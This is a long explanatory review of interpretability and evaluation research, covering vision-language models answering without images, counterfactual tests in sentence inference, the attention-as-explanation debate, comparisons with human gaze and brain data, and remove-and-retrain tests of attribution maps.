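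| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Without the images, all three models still did better than guessing, so the text contains cues. But Gemini-3-Pro gained about 37 points from the images, more than it scored without them. This conflicts with the paper's statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images for every model on every benchmark.

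Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays, without the X-rays. The model was small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

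The text-only model had been trained on this benchmark's questions, and nothing suggests that the radiologists had practised on them. Its success therefore reveals little about its medical ability, but it does show that a model can top this benchmark without seeing an X-ray. The base model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions before this training.

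### Being told to guess

Some benchmark designers screen out questions that models can answer without the image, usually by telling the model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks they tested when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects and better in five.

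They infer that the two prompts put the model into different modes, and that it uses hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it proceeds as if the image were there. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the instruction to guess also asked the model to give its reasons. Either way, screening with an instruction to guess can miss questions that a model can answer without the image.

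Their alternative, B-Clean, works as follows:

1. Give every model under comparison the full benchmark without images and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. Compare the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

This removed between 74% and 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, 240 of 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance.

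Lucky guesses explain some of the deletions. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so B-Clean would delete about half of the questions even if every one required the image. The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because they include those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. A model that sensibly combines the wording with the image will do worse on these.

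Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models included. Even among those models, small differences need caution. Two models changed order on MMMU-Pro, but their final scores were only 1.1 points apart, or about five questions.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

If a model invents visual details when there is no image, it might also do so when there is one. In *Mirage Probes* (2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for signs of this in the internal activity of two vision-language models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They ran each question with and without its image, then labelled the response given with the image. They called it "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, when run without the image, had objected that it needed it.

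They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict this label from the model's internal activity. To prevent the probes from relying on the topic, the researchers reworded each question four times and looked for two wordings of the same question that led to different labels. Probes trained on these pairs were right 57–75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. A classifier that used only the words of the responses scored 45–67%.

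Probes that used the difference between the model's internal activity with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% in one case. This is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing the two runs, and when a model writes nearly the same response twice, its internal activity is likely to be similar too.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer a* given the question Q with its probability after a bare prompt such as "What is the answer?":

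index = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | bare prompt)

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so reading the question made the correct answer about three times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less likely. From this, the researchers hypothesize that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from invented visual content.

A more basic limitation is that their label doesn't distinguish between two reasons a model may give the same answer with and without an image. The model may ignore the image, or the image and the text may both support that answer. The second case is like the OR model, in which either of two words is enough.

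### Changing the evidence instead of removing it

The same ambiguity affects every test in which a model succeeds without the evidence. Success shows that the benchmark does not require the evidence, but the model may still use it when it is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. The person would have to rely on the giveaways if the context were missing, but might still learn to do the task properly if it were included.

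A paired test can separate the two possibilities. The experimenter keeps the question the same and changes the evidence so that the correct answer changes. Take two invented models and a set of yes/no questions, each with an original image and a changed one:

| Condition | Model that uses the image | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 90% | 90% |
| Original image | 90% | 90% |
| Changed image | 88% | 10% |
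| Correct on both images | 80% | 0% |

Both models have a mirage score of 100%, so we can't distinguish them by withholding the image. But a model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both versions, so it can't be right on both. Guessing by coin toss would get both right for 25% of the pairs, the baseline for this test.

Srikanth and Rudinger built 600 such cases for sentence inference. They started from examples that a simple model had already labelled correctly, which made them especially likely to contain cues. In one case, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. She is in a green field in the original premise, so the label is "contradiction". In the new premise, she is on an ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

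A standard model trained on complete SNLI pairs labelled 76–90% of the altered examples correctly for five of the six kinds of label change. For the sixth, from "neither" to "follows", it was correct on only 42%. So the model used the premise, though less reliably for some changes than for others.

This also affects how to read an earlier result by Gururangan and colleagues, who split SNLI's test examples by whether the hypothesis-only classifier got them right. The best of three models trained on complete pairs scored 93.4% on those it got right and 72.7% on the others. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would have failed on nearly all of the second group, so this one must also have used other information.

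A model's failure without the evidence doesn't show that a dataset is free of unintended cues either, because a cue may lie in the relation between the evidence and the rest of the input. In SNLI, 8.8% of hypotheses that follow from their premise use only words found in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model given only the hypothesis can't detect this overlap.

Writing new premises by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea by borrowing text from other examples:

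1. Run the model on complete examples and keep those for which it predicts a definite relation, such as "follows" or "contradicts".
2. Replace the premise with one from a random other example. The two sentences are now almost always unrelated, so the correct label becomes "neither".
3. Count how often the model changes its answer, averaging over five random replacements.

Replacing the premise with another sentence tests the original model on an input that still consists of two normal sentences. Deleting the premise would leave an input unlike those in training. Across ten datasets, how much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the data, and models did not always use the available cues. With more examples in its prompt, the language model GPT-3 became more accurate but less likely to change its answer when the premise changed.

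However, a random replacement is an easy test because a model can detect that a sentence about a barking dog is unrelated to one about shuffling men. It could pass without being able to distinguish two premises on the same subject.

Recent work on mirages faces the same difficulty. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found mirage rates of 57–75% in 14 vision-language models. They reduced the rate to 7.5% by separately checking whether the image matches the question, but a model can still ignore a matching image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead trained models to refuse when the image was blank or belonged to another question. Across ten base models, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, though the models also began to refuse some questions that had the correct image. Mirages disappeared for blank images, and most of the remaining ones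 were responses to a wrong image of the right kind, such as a different patient's scan.

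## 2019–2026: Removing the words with the highest and lowest attention

Withholding the evidence shows whether a model can answer without it, but not which words the model uses when it has all of them. Attention weights seem to show this directly. An attention layer averages the lists of numbers that represent the words, using weights that add up to 1, so each weight looks like its word's share in the result.

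For example, an invented model classifies the review "slow film but superb". It gives each word a single value instead of a list of values, and it labels the review "positive" if the weighted average of these values is above zero.

| Word | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Average with this weight at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 | 0.78 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
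| but | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| superb | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.14 |

The weighted average is 0.50, so the answer is "positive". "Film" has the highest weight, but the answer changes only if the weight of "superb" becomes zero. In the last column, the remaining weights grow in proportion to add up to 1 again. Without "superb", for instance, the weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14.

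Researchers nevertheless often treated a high weight as a sign that a word was responsible for the answer. The weights require no extra computation and are easy to display by shading the words of a text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) list several papers that make this claim and admit that one of them had made it himself.

### Zeroing one weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the claim on models that sort questions by topic or predict a review's rating. Their main models have two attention layers, one that combines words into sentences and a second that combines sentences into a document. They tested only the second layer, so in these models each tested weight belongs to a sentence.

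1. Run the model and record its output.
2. Set the highest weight to zero and rescale the others so that they add up to 1.
3. Repeat the final classification step and compare the output with the original.
4. Do the same with a weight chosen at random from the same document.

Without the rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training, and the output might change for that reason alone.

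Zeroing the highest attention weight had a larger effect than zeroing a random one in the vast majority of cases, and in the exceptions the two weights were usually close. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when one weight exceeded the other by 0.4. In 7.6–12.2% of documents, depending on the dataset, zeroing the highest weight changed the model's decision but zeroing the random one did not. In 84.2–89.6%, neither changed the decision.

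So attention is a better guide than chance, yet most decisions stayed the same when the sentence with the most attention was removed. Repetition probably explains part of this. Serrano and Smith point out that several sentences of a question may each be enough to show that it is about sport, as in the OR model. They still found the result surprising, because these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to choose from.

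### Removing weights until the decision changes

To test groups of weights, Serrano and Smith ranked the weights and zeroed them one after another from the top until the decision changed. This resembles the most-relevant-first curves for images, except that the result is the number of removals needed. They compared four orders: highest attention first, random, by gradient, and by the gradient multiplied by the weight. The gradient measures how much a small change in a weight changes the model's confidence in its decision.

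If removing words in another order changes the decision sooner, a smaller group of words matters more than the group ranked highest by attention. In the invented review, the decision changes after two removals in attention order, "film" and then "superb". In gradient order, "superb" comes first, and removing it alone changes the decision.

The attention order often beat the random order, but the gradient order did better. In each of 16 models that mix context into their word or sentence representations, the gradient order was faster than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it was slower. In ten of these models, it was faster for more than half of all documents.

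Many decisions also changed only after many words had been removed. Some of the models had a single attention layer over all the words of a document, usually hundreds. Only a few words in such a text can have high weights, but the decision often didn't change until many words with small weights were removed too. Shading the text by attention weight, which draws the eye to three or four words, would explain these decisions poorly.

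All of these orders remove the highest-ranked weights first. Removing the lowest weights first would test the bottom of the ranking directly, and Samek and colleagues used this control for image regions. In the invented review, removing the two lowest weights leaves an average of 0.88 and the same answer, so the bottom of the ranking passes even though the top fails.

### Zeroing a weight is not deleting a word

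Most of these models pass the text through an encoder before the attention layer. A recurrent encoder processes the whole text in both directions, so the list of numbers for "film" may already contain information about "superb".

Suppose the encoder in the invented model adds 1.0, half the value of "superb", to each of the other three positions. Zeroing the weight of "superb" now leaves an average of 0.86, so the answer stays positive. If we instead delete the word before the encoder runs, none of its value spreads to the other positions, and the average is −0.14 as before (assuming that the other weights keep their proportions). Deleting the word therefore shows that the model needs "superb" to give a positive answer, although zeroing its weight suggests otherwise.

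Serrano and Smith tested this explanation by changing the encoder. In the models with a single attention layer, decisions changed after far fewer removals when the encoder mixed in only two neighbours on each side. Without any encoder, decisions changed after even fewer removals, and attention predicted the effects about as well as gradients did, or better. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports the related result that attention correlated more strongly with the effect of leaving out an encoded position than with that of leaving out the word itself.

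The gap may be wider in transformers, the design behind most current language models. These have many attention layers, each with several heads that compute their own weights in parallel. The standard version of BERT, an early and widely used transformer, has 144 heads. If a word's weight is set to zero in one head, the word can still affect the output through many other routes.

### The dispute over explanation

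Jain and Wallace had set two conditions for attention to count as a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different output. If the output stays the same, they argued, the alternative weights are an equally plausible explanation.

To check the first condition, they deleted each word from the input in turn and compared the effects with the attention weights. With recurrent encoders, the average rank correlation was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset and category. Agreement between attention weights and gradients was similarly weak, at 0.08 to 0.47, but it was much stronger, at 0.48 to 0.84, in simple models that process each word separately before averaging.

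For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the words and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste". A search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave almost the same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason is misleading, because the two words cannot both be responsible.

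One exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicate the disease. When it had classified a patient as diabetic, changing its attention usually changed the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the second argument. They wrote that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", meaning that attention offers one explanation, and finding another does not make it false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had cut out the trained part of the model that computes the weights and searched for new weights separately for every text, so no actual model had produced them. An average film review in the data has 179 words, which leaves a lot of freedom to choose weights that give the same score.

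Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. On two news datasets from the original study, models forced to weight every word equally did almost as well as normal ones, so those datasets could not settle the question. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original model's outputs while using different weights. They succeeded, but the weights could not differ from the original model's as much as when the search treated each text separately.

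Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word without its context. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the F1 scores below, which range from 0 to 1.

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes notes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
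| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. But this does not show that the original model depended on those words, because a different classifier made the predictions. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also criticises the imitation test. A model that must copy another's outputs, including its mistakes, will tend to learn the same patterns in the data and therefore similar weights.

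Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise caution to anyone looking for a single faithful account. The zeroing experiments seem to be better evidence about faithfulness because they measure how much a decision depends on the weighted parts, whereas a search for alternative weights can succeed just because a text contains the same evidence twice.

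### Attention and reading time

Attention weights are easy to compare with eye movements, since both give one number per word. *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing* (Hollenstein and Beinborn, 2021) compared the time people spent on each word with both attention and gradients. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) used eye-movement recordings of 12 people who judged the sentiment of film reviews or looked for relations in Wikipedia sentences, such as who holds which job. *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency* (Wu, Bolliger and colleagues, 2024) took gradients from models trained for the same two tasks.

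Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, studied people who read a passage to answer a question they already knew. Twenty-five people read each of the 800 passages, and they earned less the longer they took. The researchers fitted a combination of all 144 attention weights per word to the reading times.

| Source | Measure taken from the model | Correlation with reading time |
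|---|---|---|
| Hollenstein and Beinborn | Attention in the last layer | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Hollenstein and Beinborn | Gradients | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Brandl and colleagues | Attention in BERT's last layer | 0.11 (reviews), 0.09 (Wikipedia) |
| Brandl and colleagues | Attention flow through all of BERT's layers | 0.63 (reviews), 0.61 (Wikipedia) |
| Wu and colleagues | Gradients in BERT, trained for the task | 0.61 (reviews), 0.53 (Wikipedia) |
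| Zou and colleagues | Fitted combination of 144 weights | About 0.5 |

Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers and calculates how much can flow from each word to the top layer. Attention weights from the last layer alone match readers' attention poorly, which helps explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether models and people attend to the same words.

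Every figure in the table is a correlation, and ordinary properties of words account for part of it. People look longer at rare words, and a ranking by rarity alone reached 0.64 on the film reviews, slightly above BERT's attention flow. In the study by Zou and colleagues, even untrained transformers with random settings reached about 0.3, possibly in part because transformers split long words into several pieces, so a long word gets more attention even if every piece gets the same amount. After the researchers removed the influence of word length, frequency, predictability and position on the screen, the trained models' weights still predicted the remaining differences in reading time with a correlation of about 0.3.

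Higher agreement with a model doesn't mean that a person reads better, either. *Every word counts* (Brandl and Hollenstein, 2022) compared first-layer attention in multilingual models with how people read in 13 languages. Agreement was higher for people who skipped fewer words. When the same people read English as a second language, those with a larger vocabulary agreed less with the models, probably because skilled readers skip more words.

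Zou and colleagues also ran one removal test on people. For each question, participants marked up to five key words in the passage, and other people tried to answer from those words alone. They correctly answered 75.9% of questions about details and 67.6% of questions about the passage as a whole. People who read complete passages averaged 77.9% over all questions, so a few words were often nearly enough. To know how much the marked words contributed, one would also need people's accuracy without any words from the passage.

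### Giving a model the words people look at longest

Brandl and colleagues went beyond correlation by using gaze to choose a model's input. They trained BERT for both tasks, then gave it the highest-ranked words of each sentence first and gradually added the rest, recording the probability of the correct label at each step. As in the insertion test for images, a good ranking raises this probability early. The test measures whether the highest-ranked words are sufficient for a correct prediction, but not whether the model needs the words people look at longest.

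On the Wikipedia sentences, only the word rankings from two small networks trained from scratch did better than human gaze. On the film reviews, gaze did no better than the E-Z Reader, a program that simulates eye movements in ordinary reading without accounting for the task.

The kinds of words involved may explain this. For the Wikipedia task, every method tended to put names first, and a relation between people or organisations is hard to identify without their names. For the reviews, one of the small networks put more emphasis on adjectives, while the other methods more often began with nouns. Someone judging a review still has to read what it is about, which takes time even if the subject doesn't indicate the verdict.

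The same small network's ranking correlated with human gaze at 0.26 and 0.18 on the two tasks, far below BERT's attention flow, yet the words it ranked highest restored the correct answer sooner. Brandl and colleagues attribute much of this to how widely each measure spreads its scores. Readers divide their time fairly evenly over a sentence, whereas the small networks put most of their score on a few words. Similarity to human gaze therefore poorly predicted which words a model could answer from.

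### Words that help predict brain activity

Brain recordings are another source of human data, but removing words means something different in these studies. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. The researchers gave the same text to five language models and fitted a linear formula to predict the brain activity from each model's internal representations. They then used integrated gradients to score how much each preceding word contributed to this prediction, and compared these scores with how much each word contributed to predicting the next word.

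The two tasks depended on largely different words, although these overlapped more than random sets of the same size would. Predicting the next word depended more on grammar and on words at the beginning and end of the preceding text, while predicting brain activity depended more on meaning and on story elements such as characters and actions.

To check the scores, the researchers masked the highest-scoring words in the models' input. The readers in the scanner had already seen those words, so the test can show which words a model needs to predict the recorded activity, but not which words the readers needed to understand the chapter. A word can also score highly because the fitted formula makes good use of it, even if the model gives it little weight in its usual task.

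### Do the human-like heads do the work?

A more direct approach is to find the parts of a model that resemble people and remove them. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did this with attention heads, leaving the input intact.

The task is to complete a pattern such as AAABAAA, where the missing eighth symbol is B. People had solved such problems with icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and the electrical activity of their brains. Models received the same patterns as words or symbols. For each pair of the eight patterns, the researchers measured how much the brain responses differed and how much each attention head's outputs differed. A head's brain score is the correlation between these two sets of differences.

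They then switched off heads in order of this score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off the same number of random heads. For comparison, they ranked heads by how much each contributed to the correct answer, and by how consistently each represented a pattern across languages and formats. The table shows the greatest average loss in 17 models, minus the loss from switching off random heads.

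| Heads removed first | Extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Those contributing most to the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Those best representing the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Those most like the brain responses | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing the heads in the first row was bound to have a large effect, because the researchers had chosen them for their effect on the answer. Random removal is the fairer comparison for the brain-like heads. Averaged over the first 30% of heads removed, the brain-like heads mattered more than random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so they do contribute to the answer. But within a model, a head's brain score was almost uncorrelated with its contribution, with an average correlation of 0.017.

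Some of the brain-like heads, which Pinier and colleagues call novelty heads, attended to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. As the pattern changed, these heads' attention shifted in the same way as people's gaze. Yet removing heads with this profile did less damage than removing random ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 such heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%.

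A model that solves AAABAAA must still use the symbol that people look at, because that symbol is the answer. If the model can solve the problem without the novelty heads, other heads must be carrying the information. Removing heads shows which parts of the network the answer depends on. To find out whether a model relies on the same symbols as people, researchers would have to remove the symbols.

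The brain score is also coarse, because eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare. Noise in those 28 values would weaken any relation between brain scores and contributions to the answer.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

A single attention weight is a poor guide to which inputs affect a model's output, but all the weights together may be a good one. Kang, Han and colleagues tested this in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), using four models that write out their reasoning about an image. They divided each image into regions and blocked all attention from the text to a region, in every layer and head. This blocks far more of the paths from a region to the text than zeroing one weight does, although the image encoder may already have mixed some of the region's content into neighbouring regions.

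Here, a region's necessity drop is how much removing it lowers the log-probability of the text the model originally wrote. Measuring this for every region and every step of a long chain of reasoning is slow, so the researchers trained a simple formula to predict it. The formula multiplies each head's average attention to a region by a number learned for that head, then adds up the results. To learn these numbers, the researchers blocked 32 random combinations of regions in each of 2,000 examples and measured the effects.

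The results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, were typical:

| Score for each region | Agreement with measured effects | Drop after removing the top five regions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Attention averaged over all heads | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Learned combination of heads | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The plain average was only a little better than random scores. The learned combination did about as well as the best of the slower methods, in roughly a hundredth of the computing time. The attention weights therefore contain considerable information about what the model depends on, but only in some heads, and identifying those heads requires running removals.

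Zou and colleagues had also fitted a combination of heads, but to human reading times. Fitting both combinations to the same model and texts would show whether the heads that best predict where people look also best predict which text the model relies on. The answer would still depend on the removals used for training. If blocking a region disturbs a model merely because the gap is unfamiliar, the formula will predict that disturbance too.

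## 2019–2026: Missing information or unfamiliar input

A model's score can fall after a removal because evidence is missing or because the altered input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Suppose a grey square over a dog's head lowers the score for "dog" from 0.90 to 0.40. Losing the head might account for 0.45 of the fall and the square for 0.05, or the reverse. The necessity drop is 0.50 in both cases, so it doesn't separate the two effects. The sufficiency drop has the same problem, usually to a greater degree, because keeping only a small part of the image means altering nearly everything else.

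In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the effect of unfamiliar input can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, so missing information can't explain the first network's near-total failure.

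### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test of model maps, which they presented at a conference in 2019. They called it remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
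4. Repeat step 3 until there are five networks, and average their accuracy.
5. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.
6. For comparison, rank the pixels at random, and also with a simple edge detector. Neither ranking depends on the network.

The lower the new networks' accuracy, the better the map. These networks have trained on images with grey areas, so such areas are now familiar input.

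Hooker and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data in which each example had 16 numbers, only four of them informative. They removed the uninformative numbers first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy soon fell when they did not retrain the model, as if the order were a good one, but when they did retrain it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative numbers were gone.

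They then used three collections of photographs to test three common kinds of map: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals. All three seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining, removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did.

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did not help. Two variants did far better than random removal. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance instead. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other maps removed pixels scattered across the image, but they could not explain why the variants worked so well.

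### A retrained network is a different network

One objection to ROAR is that it never tests the original network on the altered images. Suppose a network recognises a bird species by its head and fails when the head is removed, although the wings would identify the species equally well. A new network trained on headless birds would learn to use the wings, and its accuracy would hardly fall. ROAR would then give a poor score to a map that correctly marked the head as the original network's evidence.

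Unlike in the OR model, the redundancy here is in the data, and the original network doesn't use it. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so it is more an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. If people also recognise the bird by its head, ROAR could hide an agreement between them and the original network.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If features are redundant, accuracy should fall suddenly once the last of them is removed, which is one reason to test several levels of removal. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy, though. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that with three kinds of map, networks retrained on CIFAR-10 kept their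 original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed.

A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps before running the test. Blurring a map uses neither the network nor the photograph, so it can't add information about what the network depends on. Yet blurring lowered the accuracy of the retrained networks, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons.

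The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. A blurred map removes solid patches, which are harder for a network to guess from neighbouring pixels than single dots are. Song and colleagues measured how ragged each map was, and on each dataset raggedness alone accounted for 82–95% of the variation in accuracy between maps. Shape may therefore partly explain why the two variants that removed whole objects succeeded.

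### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested how a network classifies unfamiliar input by blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. With a random half of each photograph covered, a ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated labels far too often, including "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which the covered photographs slightly resemble. They call this effect missingness bias.

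Two observations suggest that the network was reacting to the black squares as well as to the loss of evidence. Its answer changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first, and once a quarter of the photograph was covered, its new answers were largely unrelated to the original one. It labelled a partly covered flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black, whereas a network that had only lost some evidence might confuse a flatworm with a sea slug.

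ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image and needs a value for every pixel. An experimenter who removes part of an image must therefore fill the gap with something. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, turns each one into a list of numbers called a token, adds the square's position, and relates the tokens to each other through attention. It can process any number of tokens, so the experimenter can drop some without replacing them. A standard image has 196 squares, and if 75 are dropped, the transformer processes the other 121.

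With dropped tokens, the transformer kept its original answer much longer, and when its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the original. The transformer was also less biased than ResNet-50 when both received black squares, so part of the advantage comes from its design.

This bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues ranked the squares of each image with LIME and removed the top ones. For ResNet-50, this changed the answer about as fast as removing random squares did. For the transformer, removing squares by its own LIME ranking changed the answer fastest, while removing them at random or by ResNet-50's ranking changed it least. The LIME rankings for ResNet-50 also depended on the fill-in colour. Across eight colours, the top squares agreed hardly more than random choices would.

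Jain and colleagues also tested a form of retraining that needs less computation. They trained a ResNet-50 once on images with a random half of the squares blacked out, then used this network to compare all the rankings. Its answers became more stable, and its own LIME ranking now did best. Because this is a different network from the original, the result may not apply to a ResNet-50 already in use. The transformer behaved much the same with and without this training, so researchers can test the original transformer directly.

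In one experiment, researchers removed the people from 21,634 photographs and compared the other objects that a transformer and ResNet-50 reported before and after. The transformer's reports changed less than ResNet-50's. Some changes may be reasonable, since a person holding a racket makes a tennis ball more likely. But the difference between the networks suggests that an experimenter using ResNet-50 would overestimate how much recognising other objects depends on the people in the photograph.

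### When the outline reveals the answer

Retraining also lets the new network learn from which pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map marks the object, so the experimenter greys it out. A retrained network can then answer perfectly by checking which side is grey. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the map gets a bad score even though it marked the right pixels.

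Rong and colleagues express the problem in terms of mutual information:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C is the correct category and M is the mask, the set of removed pixels. The left side is the information about the category in the altered image, which limits the accuracy of a retrained network. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is what the mask's shape shows about the category. The last term is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. It cancels the second term if the image doesn't indicate at all where the mask was.

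In the left-or-right example, the category amounts to one bit, the answer to a single yes/no question:

| Fill-in | Remaining pixels | Mask's shape | Cancelled | Total | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| Perfectly disguised | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |

The leak can also make a map look better than it is. When experimenters remove the least relevant pixels first, a map scores well if accuracy stays high, and information from the mask's shape helps keep accuracy high. Rong and colleagues attribute many of the contradictions between the two removal orders to this leak.

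Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each removed pixel with an average of its neighbours plus some noise, so that the hole is hard to find. If the neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves a system of equations for all the missing values together. Rong and colleagues report that the rankings of maps from the two removal orders are much more consistent with this fill-in. They also found that retraining then made little difference, so they leave it out, which saves up to 99% of the computing time.

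The choice of fill-in can change whether a map scores well or badly. In the comparison by Vandersmissen and Oramas, integrated gradients had the best deletion score but came second to last on ROAD. It scored 0.292 on ROAD, where lower is better and the best map scored 0.166. Its top pixels are often scattered, so replacing them with a uniform colour in the deletion test may have affected the network more by creating unfamiliar input than by removing evidence.

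Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improved its ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, so ROAD still favours solid patches. It also fills in removed pixels by averaging their neighbours, which works better for scattered pixels than for large regions. If the experimenter removes a whole dog, ROAD can only spread the surrounding colours across the gap, leaving a smooth patch that a network could easily detect.

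### Gaps in a sentence

Deleting words leaves no gap in the text, but it can produce a sentence that nobody would write or one with a different meaning. For example, deleting "dull but" from "not dull but moving" leaves "not moving". The model's answer should then change, even though "dull" and "but" were hardly evidence that the review was positive.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, compared two ways of removing the words that people had not marked: deleting them and replacing them with a placeholder. For BERT and ModernBERT, the placeholder was the mask token, which stands for a hidden word and which both models had seen in their initial training. Two other models have no such token, so the researchers used a random list of numbers instead. Deletion and masking gave similar sufficiency drops. This is only mildly reassuring, because both methods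 leave incomplete sentences and may distort the result in the same way.

A sufficiency test keeps only the marked words, which make up 46% of the average film review snippet but only 1% of the average input in a task of spotting certain kinds of phrase. It leaves nearly half a sentence in the first case and about one word in the second, so the two drops are not really comparable.

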